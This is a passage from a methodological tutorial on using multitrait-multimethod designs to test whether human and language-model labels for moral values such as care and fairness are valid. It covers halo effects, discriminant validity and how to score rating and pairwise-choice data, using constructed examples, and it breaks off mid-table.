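# Multitrait-multimethod designs for testing moral and value labels

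## Why raters can agree on a value label that measures something else

The multitrait-multimethod design is a way to check whether scores measure what they are meant to measure. A researcher measures several attributes, which psychologists call traits, by several methods, then correlates every set of scores with every other to see which go together. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, 1959) proposed the design for psychological tests of ability and personality. The same problem now arises with moral labels. People and language models label large numbers of texts, actions and AI outputs for values such as care, fairness or authority, and the usual argument for trusting the labels is that the raters agreed.

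In a constructed example, four raters read 200 short texts about local disputes. Working separately, they use a single form to score each text from 1 to 7 on how far it appeals to care and how far it appeals to fairness. Any two raters' scores correlate at .72 on care and at about the same level on fairness. Most project leads would accept these labels. Then somebody rereads the highest-scoring texts and notices that they are the angry ones. A furious letter about parking has a 6 on both scales, while a calm paragraph asking the council to keep a clinic open for elderly patients has a 2 on care. The raters had largely scored how heated each text was, so their agreement did not show that the labels measured care or fairness.

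The four raters' agreement is real, and it shows that a fifth rater with the same form would probably produce much the same numbers. But it doesn't show that the numbers track care. In measurement theory, the *construct* is what a label should capture, here how far a text appeals to care, and nobody can observe it directly. *Reliability* is agreement between two efforts to measure the same thing in nearly the same way. *Validity* is the degree to which a label captures the construct it names. The four raters' labels are quite reliable but much less valid. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), which deals with AI in education, gives a simpler example, in which annotators who take "student engagement" to mean raised hands can agree almost perfectly and still miss every pupil who engages quietly.

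*Method* is everything about how a label is produced except the value itself: the response format, the wording and order of the questions, the screen layout, the type of rater. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that even a language model's yes/no verdict on a moral question depends partly on the answer word, its printed position and the label attached to it. Campbell and Fiske called every test a "trait-method unit" because every measurement of a trait uses some method. Both the trait and the method produce systematic differences among the scores.

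Most of the values that labellers use come from two lists. Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into five foundations, which *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) describes as care (protecting the vulnerable), fairness (sustaining cooperation), loyalty (binding groups together), authority (ordering hierarchy) and sanctity (preserving purity). Psychologists use a 30-item questionnaire to measure how strongly people hold these concerns, and annotators apply the same categories to texts. Shalom Schwartz's theory has ten basic values (nineteen in a refined version), such as security, achievement and benevolence, arranged in a circle where neighbours share aims and opposites conflict. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023) surveyed 92 papers on morality in language processing. It found that 49 built on moral foundations,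 six used Schwartz, and 61 did not define the moral terms they used. When nobody has written down what "care" covers, the rating form and the rater's habits have more influence on the label.

### What agreement is made of

A simple model makes the problem exact. Write the score that a rater gives a text as

score = *a* × value + *b* × method + error

Here "value" is how much the text actually appeals to care, "method" is the form's effect on that text's score regardless of its care content, and "error" is the remainder, which varies from rater to rater and is unrelated to anything else. Value, method and the score are standardised to mean 0 and variance 1 across the 200 texts, and the model assumes that value and method are uncorrelated across texts, so the error has variance 1 − *a*² − *b*².

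The method term can matter even when every text is rated on the same form. A correlation is computed across texts, so a procedure affects it only by acting on some texts more than on others. A bare seven-point scale with no definitions can do that if hurried raters fall back on the most noticeable thing in the texts, and that thing is anger. A form that raised every score by one point would leave the correlations unchanged. Correlations can therefore miss large differences in how harshly raters score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had twelve language models mark 977 Brazilian school essays. Their correlations with human marks all fell between .47 and .56, yet the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on a 1000-point scale.

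Now take two raters who use the same form. Their scores for a text are *a* × value + *b* × method + error₁ and *a* × value + *b* × method + error₂. Multiply them and average over the texts. The squared value term averages to *a*², the squared method term to *b*², and every cross-product averages to zero. The scores have variance 1, so this average is their correlation:

same method: correlation = *a*² + *b*²

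Suppose instead that the raters use different methods whose effects on the texts are unrelated, say the form and a task in which raters choose between pairs of texts. The second rater's score then contains a different method term, its product with the first averages to zero, and only the value remains:

different methods, unrelated effects: correlation = *a*₁ × *a*₂

With *a* = *b* = 0.6, two raters using the same form agree at .36 + .36 = .72, and half of that agreement comes from the shared method. A rater using an unrelated method with the same *a* would agree with either of them at only .36. The project lead can't tell from .72 alone how much of the agreement comes from the method, because very different mixtures of trait and method produce the same figure. For these constructed cases, the last column assumes that the other method has the same *a*.

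| Weight of value (*a*) | Weight of method (*b*) | Agreement on the same form | Agreement with an unrelated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| .85 | 0 | .72 | .72 |
| .60 | .60 | .72 | .36 |
| 0 | .85 | .72 | 0 |

Adding raters does not help much. Averaging reduces error, because errors differ from rater to rater, but it leaves the method term in place, because all raters share it. With *a* = *b* = 0.6, a single rater's scores correlate with the true value at .60. The average of ten raters correlates with it at .69, and adding more raters on that form cannot raise the correlation above .71. Agreement between two such panels of ten rises to .96, which makes the labels look far better when they are only slightly better. Sunkavalli found the same pattern with real judges, where repeated calls to a model made its essay marks stable but not more accurate.

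### Why Campbell and Fiske asked for several traits and several methods

Campbell and Fiske placed reliability and validity on a continuum. Both come from comparing two measurements of the same trait, but reliability is agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, while validity is agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Correlating two halves of one test is slightly closer to validity than giving the whole test twice in a row, because the halves contain different items. On this view, two annotators who use the same codebook and the same screen are near the reliability end, however well they agree. A person and a language model using the same codebook are somewhat closer to validity. How much closer depends on whether the problem with the label comes from something they share, such as the codebook.

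The constructed raters show why a test needs more than one method and more than one trait. Suppose that care and fairness scores from the form correlate at .46. Texts that appeal to care may also tend to appeal to fairness, or the form may raise both scores on the same texts. If *r* is the true correlation between the two values, the model predicts a correlation of *a*² × *r* + *b*² between their scores when both come from one method. This equals .46 with no method effect (*a* = .85, *b* = 0, *r* = .64), but also with a strong one (*a* = *b* = .6, *r* = .28). Both accounts predict rater agreement of .72, so more scores from the form cannot distinguish them. Care scores from an unrelated method can, because they should correlate with the form's care scores at .72 if there is no method effect and at .36 if there is a strong one.

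The reverse design, which scores one value by two methods, is also insufficient. If the form and the paired-choice task agree at .50 on care, both may be measuring care, or both may be affected by the length of the text. If care scores from the form agree nearly as well with fairness scores from the choice task, the .50 has little to do with care in particular. Campbell and Fiske therefore wanted both convergent evidence (scores for the same trait from different methods agree) and discriminant evidence (scores for different traits stay as distinct as the theory says they should). They pointed out that a test can fail by correlating too highly with tests of other things, and they set out comparisons for checking both kinds of evidence within one table of correlations. In the literature of their day, they mostly found studies of one trait with two methods or several traits with one.

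They also cautioned that what counts as method depends on what the tester wants to measure. A tendency to agree with any statement is a nuisance in a test of political attitudes, but it is the trait being measured in a study of acquiescence. In the constructed example, heat spoils the care labels, but the same labels would be a fairly good measure for a researcher studying anger in local politics.

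### The halo effect

In 1920, Edward Thorndike described one kind of method variance, which he called the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person influences the ratings of particular qualities. His evidence, as Campbell and Fiske recount it, included a correlation of .63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices. He thought this was too high to believe, but that judgment rested on common sense. Someone who thought that intelligent people speak well could have accepted the correlation as real, and ratings from a single method could not settle the disagreement.

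T. L. Kelley and A. C. Krey published data in 1934 that allowed a better test, because they had measured schoolchildren's traits with both peer ratings and a word-association test. Peer ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, nearly as high as the reliabilities of the ratings themselves, which were .82 for courtesy and .80 for honesty. Rated courtesy correlated at only .13 with tested courtesy, and rated honesty at only .12 with tested honesty. Rated honesty correlated slightly more with tested courtesy, at .14. Campbell and Fiske interpreted these results as showing strong method effects and "almost total invalidity", even though they had printed only the four most valid of the eight traits.

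The result is slightly weaker evidence against the peer ratings than it looks, because the word-association test had reliabilities of only .28 for courtesy and .38 for honesty, and a noisy test cannot correlate highly with anything. The standard correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. It raises the cross-method correlations to about .27 and .22, but it also raises the correlation between rated courtesy and rated honesty to about .91, so a large gap remains. The data cannot show which method is at fault. The pupils may have rated general likeability, the association test may have had little to do with courtesy or honesty, and quite possibly both are true.

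This can also happen without impressionable judges. Campbell and Fiske also reanalysed a 1937 experiment on drives in albino rats. Hunger and thirst, both measured by running in an activity wheel, correlated at .87, about the same as the reliabilities of the two measures (.83 and .92). The wheel apparently measured something like general activity.

Language models that score several qualities of a text have the same problem as the pupils. In Sunkavalli's study, sub-scores that a judge produced in a single call shared a common impression beyond what the essays' actual quality explained, and asking for each sub-score in a separate call halved the effect. It remains open whether models are worse than people in this respect. A first comparison suggested that their halo was at or above the range of trained human raters, but a stricter one on the same essays and scales found no credible excess.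 *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (Li and Chaturvedi, 2026) used human scores to sort texts by whether the quality being judged was in line or out of line with the text's other qualities. A judge who keeps the qualities apart should do equally well on both groups. For factual consistency in news summaries, three general-purpose judges' correlations with the human scores were 0.12 to 0.22 lower on the out-of-line texts. For a procedure that checked a summary's facts one by one, the gap was only 0.05 or 0.06 and not statistically significant. The general-purpose judges scored one quality at a time, which evidently reduces halo but does not remove it.

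Care and fairness are obvious candidates for this problem. In the Norwegian questionnaire data, people's care and fairness scores correlate at .61, while the care scale's internal consistency, a common estimate of reliability, is .62. This resembles Kelley and Krey's result. But the same questionnaire yields correlations of only .08 to .37 between those two foundations and the other three, so a general habit of choosing high or low answers cannot fully explain the overlap. Either people who value one also tend to value the other, as moral foundations researchers tend to think, or something about the care and fairness items raises the correlation. The correlation is lower in annotated texts. *MoVa* (2025), a study of automatic classification of morals and values, reports .21 for care and fairness across three datasets, with the ten pairs of foundations ranging from .12 to .24. The two figures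 are not directly comparable, since one concerns people and the other texts, and correlations between yes/no labels tend to be low.

*MoVa* cites these overlaps as a reason to have a model predict all five labels together. This is sensible for matching existing labels but less clearly so for measuring values. If part of the overlap comes from a halo effect in the annotators' judgments, a model that uses the overlap will reproduce that effect and match their labels more accurately as a result.

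### What annotation teams check now

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They concluded that the field commonly reduces quality to agreement. Seven of the ten interviewees computed agreement between raters. Four said that high agreement does not imply correct labels, but teams still pursued it because outsiders expect to see it before they accept a dataset. None of the ten reported checking discriminant validity. The interviews cannot establish how common these practices are, since all ten researchers were in North America and recruited through contacts, but they closely match the written literature. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement statistics, repeats an older warning that oversimplified or biased guidelines can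 produce high agreement, and adds that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the material.

One interview shows that pursuing agreement can change what a label measures. A team was coding trial transcripts for gender stereotyping, but lawyers and witnesses interrupted one another so often that coders could not tell whether to code a broken-up exchange once or three times. The team switched to coding longer stretches of text to raise agreement, and believed that it did. A remark about a woman's sexual behaviour that came up three times in one stretch then counted only once, although the interviewee believed that repetition adds to its effect on listeners. The count therefore became a worse measure of what the jury heard.

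When social scientists validate the labels they get from language models, they nearly always check convergent validity, and often nothing else. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, reviewed 2,143 papers from eight flagship journals and found 27 in which researchers prompted a model to measure a social concept, for a total of 50 measurement tasks. The researchers checked convergent validity for 38 of the tasks, mostly by comparing the model's labels with human ones, and reported no validation for eight. Of the 42 tasks with any validation, 28 had only one kind of check.

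Comparing a model's labels with human labels is a better test than comparing copies of one procedure, but it is weaker than it appears. Agreement equals *a*₁ × *a*₂, the product of the trait weights, only if the two methods' effects are unrelated. If those effects correlate at some level *m*, agreement becomes *a*₁ × *a*₂ + *b*₁ × *b*₂ × *m*, where the *b*s are the method weights. With all four weights at 0.6 and *m* = .5, a model and a human agree at .54 instead of .36, and the difference is shared method variance. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a realistic example: a toxicity classifier can match human labels well because the classifier and the human raters both mark African American English as toxic. Two language models can also share a habit. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the morals of stories for Schwartz's ten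 values, and both found more values in morals written by models than in morals written by people. This rules out a quirk of one labeller, but not an effect of the prompt that both received or a shared preference for the explicit phrasing that models produce.

Desai and colleagues suggest a check for this problem. Someone using a model to find worries about safety in residents' comments should also test whether it can tell those worries apart from comments that are negative about the neighbourhood but unrelated to safety. For the constructed texts, the equivalent would be a batch of furious letters that make no appeal to care.

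How rare such checks are depends on the standard. Li and colleagues audited 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed computational measures of social concepts. They judged reliability fully demonstrated in eleven, convergent validity in one and discriminant validity in none. Their figure for convergent validity is far below Desai and colleagues' 38 in 50 mostly because Desai and colleagues counted any comparison with accepted labels of the same concept, while Li and colleagues required an independent, external measure. For discriminant validity, Li and colleagues checked whether a score was distinct from nuisances such as topic and length, whereas Campbell and Fiske checked whether it was distinct from other traits. Li and colleagues coded what papers reported, which may be less than what researchers did, and they mention no second coder. They gave eleven papers partial credit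 for discriminant validity, usually for a careful design or a verbal argument. One of these presents the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, a large set of tweets that annotators labelled for the five foundations. Its creators reported chance-corrected agreement among trained annotators and grounded the categories in theory. They did not compare the labels with an independent measure of the same foundations or test whether the labels were separate from other features of the tweets.

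## Choosing the values, the texts and who labels what

Every correlation is computed across a set of units, and a team has to decide what those units are before it chooses anything else. If the units are texts, a correlation between two sets of care scores shows whether the texts that score high by one method also score high by the other, which is evidence about the labels. If the units are people, it shows whether those who score high on one test of concern for care also score high on another, which a researcher needs to know to say whose values are strong. If the units are language models, the question is which models hold which values, or at least behave as if they do.

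Campbell and Fiske studied people and, in one case, rats, and most later work also studies people. For example, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, correlated five kinds of motivation and achievement in five school subjects across 18,047 students. A labelling team has to adapt this literature's advice to texts, so it needs an adequate sample of texts where Campbell and Fiske ask for an adequate sample of individuals.

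Evidence for one kind of unit does not carry over to another. In this constructed example, three people judge how strongly three texts appeal to care, once on a seven-point scale and once by writing a comment that a coder scores from 1 to 7.

| | Clinic | Parking | School meals | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, scale | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Ana, comment | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben, scale | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
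| Ben, comment | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Cai, scale | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Cai, comment | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Text's average, scale | 6 | 2 | 4 | |
| Text's average, comment | 6 | 2 | 4 | |

The two methods agree perfectly on how the texts differ, but they rank the three people in opposite orders. Ana is the most generous on the scale and the least generous in writing. Averaging over people cancels their personal habits and leaves the differences between texts, while averaging over texts leaves only the habits. Real data will rarely be this extreme, but a team that had validated only its text labels would have no evidence that Ana sees more care in the world than Cai.

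The gap can be just as wide with language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about how such models behave and put each one to 25 models 30 times. The answers were stable and formed five consistent scales, including verbosity and guardedness (how cautious a model is and how readily it refuses). Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the same models' writing. Across the 25 models, self-described and human-rated behaviour correlated at only .09 on average, although the human ratings correlated at .51 with ratings by judge models. For guardedness, which the human raters scored most reliably, the correlation between self-described and human-rated behaviour was −.14. Even within the questionnaire, the models' rankings on plain statements were unrelated to their rankings on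 short scenarios about the same tendencies. Skill at labelling is distinct from both self-description and behaviour, since a model could label texts accurately for care without giving care any weight in its own answers.

The choice of unit also affects precision, because a team can usually find more texts but the number of models is limited. An observed correlation of .50 has a 95% interval of roughly .39 to .60 across 200 texts, and roughly .13 to .75 across 25 models. Contreras's most promising result, .40 for verbosity, had an interval from −.18 to .70.

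### Three values, including a close pair

A study needs at least two values, and three are much better. With two, each method yields only one correlation between values, so there is no pattern to compare across methods. With three, a team can check whether care and fairness are the most strongly correlated pair on the rating scale and in every other format. DeCastellarnau, Revilla and Weber (2023), in *Proposal for one 3-group SB-MTMM experiment in ESS Round 9*, also note that researchers usually need three traits and three methods to estimate models that separate trait effects from method effects.

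Which values a team includes matters more than how many. Campbell and Fiske pointed out that testers can show that a measure overlaps little with the other traits in the matrix, but not that it is distinct from all other traits. Their example was social poise, which a tester could probably distinguish easily from aesthetic interests but should also distinguish from leadership. Similarly, a team that compares care only with authority and sanctity can't tell whether its care labels also reflect fairness.

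Including closely related values can reveal whether a questionnaire separates them, as research on Schwartz's values shows. In his portrait questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to them. Researchers who analysed a 21-item version in the European Social Survey found three pairs of neighbouring values so highly correlated that they could not model the ten values separately: universalism (the welfare of everyone and of nature) with benevolence (the welfare of people close by), conformity with tradition, and power with achievement. One proposed remedy was to merge each pair.

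Beierlein, Davidov and colleagues (2012), in *Testing the discriminant validity of Schwartz’ Portrait Value Questionnaire items*, looked instead for faults in the items, using answers from 1,966 Germans to the full 40-item version. An item about being rich, meant to measure power, also reflected achievement. Universalism split into concern for society and concern for nature, and concern for society correlated almost as strongly with benevolence (.69) as with concern for nature (.70). The original items were chosen to cover the full breadth of each value, which made them overlap with neighbouring values.

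In a second study, Beierlein and colleagues gave 325 students new items, each written to measure one narrower part of a value. The eleven resulting values were separable, with the highest correlation at .58, between security and conformity. The pairs that had been hard to separate before now correlated at .48 for benevolence and the societal part of universalism, .37 for power and achievement, and .34 for tradition and conformity. Some of this improvement comes from redefining the values, since "achievement" now covered ambition but not showing off one's success. The sample also changed, and the researchers dropped two items after seeing the results. Every item used the same response format, so the study cannot show how much of the remaining overlap comes from that format. But the original problem was real, and researchers would have missed it if they had compared universalism only with power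 or hedonism, because a universalism item that also measures a little benevolence still looks distinct from those values.

Those correlations are across people, so they do not show that labellers will confuse the same values in texts, but separate evidence suggests that they do. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had language models name the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts. In the 20 runs with usable output, the models chose a neighbouring value on Schwartz's circle in 50.9% of their errors, against 24.4% expected from their general preferences for certain labels. They called 29.5% of universalism texts benevolence but made the reverse mistake only 2.9% of the time. When they chose a neighbouring value by mistake, the reference value was still among their top three choices 87.5% of the time. The models could evidently find the right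 region of the circle, but a test with three distant values would have overstated their precision. Part of the confusion may come from the names, since the models saw the ten value labels without definitions. But the task is also hard for people, as two annotators with a written guide chose the same value for only 62.4% of the texts.

The third value should be one that the team expects to be unrelated or opposed to one of the others, because a correlation between scores for unrelated values has to come from something other than the values, such as the rating method. Suppose that care and authority are unrelated across the texts and that the rating form has the weights from the constructed example, .6 for value and .6 for method. Care and authority scores from the form will then correlate at .36 instead of about zero, entirely because of the method effect.

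DeCastellarnau and colleagues advise choosing three questions whose answers correlate, but not all to a similar degree, because the statistical models otherwise run into estimation problems. Two closely related values and a distant third give unequal correlations. If the third is uncorrelated with the other two, the table is easier to read, but the model may be harder to fit. A team that mainly wants a fitted model could choose a third value that overlaps slightly with the other two.

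The team should write down the correlations it expects between values before labelling begins. Otherwise its members can argue indefinitely over whether a correlation is too high. A rough order is enough, such as care and fairness closest and authority near zero with both. The expected correlations have to be across the units in the study. The correlation between care and fairness in the Norwegian questionnaire is across people, so it is a poor guide to how the two correlate across texts.

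### Texts that separate the values

The texts need to vary on every value. Campbell and Fiske warned that a narrow range on a trait lowers its correlations, and that it is worse when the range is narrow for some traits and wide for others. Suppose the constructed collection has so few appeals to authority that authority content varies half as much from text to text as care content does, while the raters and forms work equally well for both. On care, the form correlates .72 with itself and .36 with an unrelated method. On authority, these correlations drop to .62 and .12. A reader would blame the authority labels for a problem caused by the choice of texts.

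Random sampling from ordinary text often produces this problem, since most texts do not appeal to any given value. To avoid it, Chetvergov and colleagues started with 70,649 texts, kept those that two models labeled with the same value, and took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value. This gave each value the same number of texts, but texts on which two models agree are probably easy for other models too. The filter was also much stricter for some values than for others. The second model's labels matched 58% of the first model's power labels but only 19% of its stimulation labels.

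Picking texts value by value also builds in a correlation. If a team collected equal numbers of care, fairness and authority texts, with no text appealing to more than one value, any two of the values would correlate at −.5 in the texts themselves, before any rating. The opposite problem is more common in natural material. If every text that appeals to care also appeals to fairness, and to the same degree, then perfect care labels and perfect fairness labels are identical. No procedure could pass a test of discriminant validity on such texts, so failing one would not be evidence against the procedure.

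The remedy is to cross the values, so that each appears with and without the others. *Value Entanglement* (2026) did this for different kinds of "good", using two sets of 68 sentences built around 17 actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral. Moral value varied independently of grammatical correctness in one set and of price in the other. If a model's moral and grammatical ratings are still correlated on such sentences, the correlation does not come from the sentences.

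For the constructed example, two editors who take no part in the labelling assemble the 200 texts about local disputes to this plan:

| | Appeals to fairness | Does not appeal to fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals to care | 64 | 36 |
| Does not appeal to care | 36 | 64 |

Care and fairness are positively correlated (.28) in this plan, as one would expect in real disputes, but 72 texts appeal to only one of the two. Half the texts in each of the four combinations of care and fairness appeal to authority, so authority is unrelated to both. Half of each resulting group is furious and half is calm, so heat is unrelated to all three values. This matches the assumption in the simple model of scores that value and method are uncorrelated. The smallest groups still have nine texts.

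The plan depends on the editors' judgement. *Value Entanglement* could take its prices from actual retail costs and check its moral ratings with human participants, but care has no external standard like retail prices, and editors who shared the raters' misunderstanding of it would build that misunderstanding into the texts. A crossed collection is also artificial. It shows whether a procedure can tell care from fairness, but its correlations do not describe ordinary letters to the council, so a team that plans to label ordinary letters should also test the procedure on a random sample of them.

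### Who uses which format

The most obvious plan is to have every rater use every format on every text. The same people then produce all the scores, so differences between formats cannot come from differences between groups of raters. But this plan allows carry-over, in which a rater's earlier answers influence later ones. A rater who has just written that a letter demands equal treatment is unlikely to give it a low fairness score a few minutes later. The formats will therefore agree more than if the ratings were independent, and the labels will look more valid than they are.

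Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, repeated an early question at the end of a web survey, on average 127 questions and 20 minutes later. Sixty per cent of respondents could reproduce their earlier answer, and the researchers estimated that 17% did so from memory. Neither a longer gap nor an extra task designed to disrupt memory made a difference. A labeller with 200 texts will probably remember a smaller share of their scores, and remembering a score of 6 doesn't directly determine which of two texts to choose, but the labeller can easily reuse the judgement behind the score, that this is a letter about fairness.

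Carry-over can also occur between raters. In Campbell and Fiske's data on trainee psychologists, the assessment staff saw the trainees' self-ratings and teammates' ratings before giving their own. Staff and teammate ratings of assertiveness correlated at .71, while teammate and self-ratings correlated at only .46. Seeing the earlier ratings may not explain the whole gap, because staff and teammates also judged the trainees from the outside.

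When the raters are language models, a team can avoid most of this by asking each question in a fresh conversation, as Contreras did. Earlier answers then can't affect later ones, though the model's general tendencies still can.

A second plan gives each format to a separate group of raters. Nobody sees a text twice, each person has less work, and a rater's scores in one format cannot influence their scores in another. But differences between the formats are then confounded with differences between the groups. Random assignment from a single pool makes the groups alike on average, which helps a lot with fifty raters per format and not very much with four. The plan also works only when the units are texts, because each text then has a score from every format. If the units are people, each person has scores from only one format, so there is nothing to correlate across formats.

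Survey researchers, whose units are people, therefore needed something in between. In the split-ballot design that Saris, Satorra and Coenders proposed in 2004, random groups of respondents each answer the same questions in only some of the formats. DeCastellarnau and colleagues set out the full three-group version for the European Social Survey. With the formats of the constructed example, it would look like this:

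| | Early in the session | Late in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Rating scale | Choice between texts |
| Group 2 | Choice between texts | Free text |
| Group 3 | Free text | Rating scale |

With three groups, everyone answers twice instead of three times, each group covers a different pair of formats, and each format comes early for one group and late for another. The survey places the repeats as late as possible, with an introduction asking respondents to treat them as new questions. Carry-over is smaller than in the full plan but still present, and each correlation between formats rests on only a third of the sample. The analyst also needs a statistical model to join the three incomplete tables, and that model can fail. *The split-ballot multitrait-multimethod approach* (2011) found in simulations that three groups work better than two. In the two-group version, everyone usually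 answers in one shared format and each half answers in one of the other two, so nobody answers in both of those. This can still work well, depending on how large the correlations between the traits are and how much they differ, which is another reason to plan those correlations.

A labelling team whose units are texts can also rotate the texts. Each group of raters uses all three formats, but applies each one to a different third of the collection, so no rater sees the same text twice. A strict group lowers the scores of the texts it rates, so the team has to correct for this before calculating correlations.

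### The constructed example in full

The constructed example uses separate raters for each format, which is the simplest plan that suits texts. Twelve raters from one pool are randomly assigned, four to each format, and all judge the 200 texts for care, fairness and authority. The rating group uses the same seven-point form as before. The choice group sees two texts side by side and picks the one that appeals more to the value being judged. The free-text group writes a sentence or two on what each text appeals to, and a coder who sees only those sentences scores them for the three values.

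The team chooses very different formats because Campbell and Fiske wanted methods with no prior reason to share method variance. A five-point and a seven-point version of the same form would share nearly all of their method variance. Before the work starts, the team records that it expects care and fairness to be moderately related in every format, and authority to be close to unrelated to both.

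With only four people per format, chance could easily make the groups differ. If the free-text group includes two people who read every complaint as a demand for fairness, their reading will affect all the free-text scores and look like an effect of the format.

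## Turning ratings, pairwise choices, free text and vignettes into comparable scores

The twelve raters in the constructed example produce numbers, choices and sentences, which the team must convert into scores before correlating them. For each combination of format and value, the team needs a column of 200 scores, one per text, with higher scores meaning a stronger appeal to the value. Three formats and three values make nine columns. The columns can have different units and starting points, because these don't affect correlations. The scores only have to put the texts in the right order, with roughly the right gaps between them.

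The conversion from answers to numbers is part of the method, so it can add method variance of its own.

### Ratings

People use rating scales differently, so averaging the four raters' numbers for each text gives some raters more influence than others. Suppose Dora's care ratings cover the whole scale, with a standard deviation of 2.1, while Emil's stay between 3 and 5, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Dora then has three times Emil's influence on the order of the texts, only because she uses more of the scale. Subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives all raters equal influence. This is safe in the constructed example because all four raters see all 200 texts. If Dora had seen only the texts with the strongest appeals, her high mean might be correct, and subtracting it would remove real differences.

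Subtracting the mean also deals with the simplest form of acquiescence, in which a rater leans towards "yes, this appeals to care" by about the same amount on every text. Acquiescence does more damage when it varies with the text, for instance if raters agree more readily about long or vague letters. One check is to ask about both sides of a choice, as in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, which has models rate how acceptable one course of action is and, in a separate condition, how acceptable the alternative is. If a rater gives 8 out of 10 to one course and 7 to the other, a balanced score for the first reverses the 7 to 3 and averages it with the 8, giving 5.5. High ratings for both courses don't prove acquiescence, since both may be fairly acceptable, but they would be hard to explain otherwise if they appeared on nearly every dilemma.

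The numbers printed on the scale also affect the ratings. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), which tests how scale design affects the scores that language models give to texts, reviews earlier evidence about people. When researchers labelled a seven-point scale from −3 to +3 instead of 1 to 7, answers moved towards the positive end. The shift matters if it bunches scores at the top, because that shrinks the differences among the highest-scoring texts. The numbering can also change what a rating of a value label means. A 1 on a scale from 1 to 7 suggests that a letter has no appeal to care, while a −3 suggests that it is hostile to care. The team has to decide where a letter that mocks concern for the elderly belongs, and write the decision on the form. Evidence on how many points a scale should have is inconclusive.

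With language models, the team can average ratings over many runs or, where the model's probabilities are available, calculate the expected rating directly. Contreras compared the two methods on the seven models with available probabilities, and the scores correlated at .999. The choice of method evidently matters very little, at least for that questionnaire.

None of these corrections removes a halo effect that all four raters share.

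### Choices between two texts

Asking raters which of two texts appeals more to care avoids acquiescence and extreme responding, because they can't give both texts a high score. But each answer shows only which text the rater chose, and the team needs a score for each text.

The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each text *i* has a score *s*ᵢ, and the probability that a rater picks text *i* over text *j* is

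P(*i* over *j*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*ᵢ) + exp(*s*ⱼ))

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, where the natural logarithm of the odds that *i* wins is *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ. Only the gap between two scores matters, so the zero point is arbitrary, and analysts often set the average score to zero. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

In this constructed case, thirty raters judge each pair of three texts for care.

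| Pair | Raters who chose the text named first | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, school meals | 20 of 30 | 2 to 1 | 0.69 |
| School meals, parking | 20 of 30 | 2 to 1 | 0.69 |
| Clinic, parking | 24 of 30 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |

The two gaps of 0.69 sum to the gap of 1.39, apart from rounding, so scores of 0.69 for the clinic letter, 0 for school meals and −0.69 for parking reproduce the data exactly. If only 18 of the 30 raters had chosen the clinic letter over the parking letter, the gaps would no longer add up, and the best-fitting scores would shrink to 0.37, 0 and −0.37. These scores predict that 68% of raters would pick the clinic over parking, when 60% did, and that 59% would pick the clinic over school meals, when 67% did. With 30 raters, misses of this size could be chance. If they persisted in a larger sample, they would suggest that raters are not comparing the letters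 on a single quality. Perhaps raters compare the clinic and school meals letters on care, but switch to fury when one of the letters is the furious one about parking.

Pairwise choices take more judgments than ratings. With 200 texts there are 19,900 possible pairs for each value. Even if each text appears in only 20 comparisons per value, the team needs 2,000 choices per value. Across the three values, each of its four raters has to make 1,500 choices, compared with 600 ratings each in the rating group. The comparisons also have to connect the whole collection. If a team pairs furious letters only with furious ones and calm with calm, so that heat cannot decide a choice, the model can't place one group's scores relative to the other's. The constructed team could standardise the scores within each group and combine them, because it built its collection so that heat is unrelated to the values,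 which a team with ordinary letters couldn't assume.

Ties hidden by forced choice are a harder problem. Half of the 200 constructed texts do not appeal to care, so in about a quarter of random pairs neither text does. On the rating scale, both would get a 1. In a forced choice, raters have to pick one, and if they break such ties by picking the angrier text, the care scores will partly reflect anger.

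*Mind the Gap* (2026) suggests that many forced choices may hide ties, at least when the chooser is a language model. When 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their stated preferences, neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of responses, depending on the model. Some of these answers may reflect caution rather than indifference, but a forced choice would have recorded a preference every time. The simplest remedy is to offer an "about the same" option and use a version of the Bradley-Terry model that treats a tie as a middle outcome between the two wins.

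### Choices between two values

In a different but similar-looking task, the rater sees one text and says whether it appeals more to care or to fairness. Repeating this for all three pairs of values gives each value between zero and two wins per text. These scores are *ipsative*, meaning they sum to a constant for each text (here three), so one value can gain only if another loses.

Care and fairness scores can rise together when raters choose between texts, but not when they choose between values. A letter can win its comparisons with other texts on both care and fairness. In the constructed table below, the ratings show how strongly each text appeals to each value, and the wins are what a perfectly accurate rater would produce by choosing between values.

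| Text | Care rating | Fairness rating | Authority rating | Care wins | Fairness wins | Authority wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
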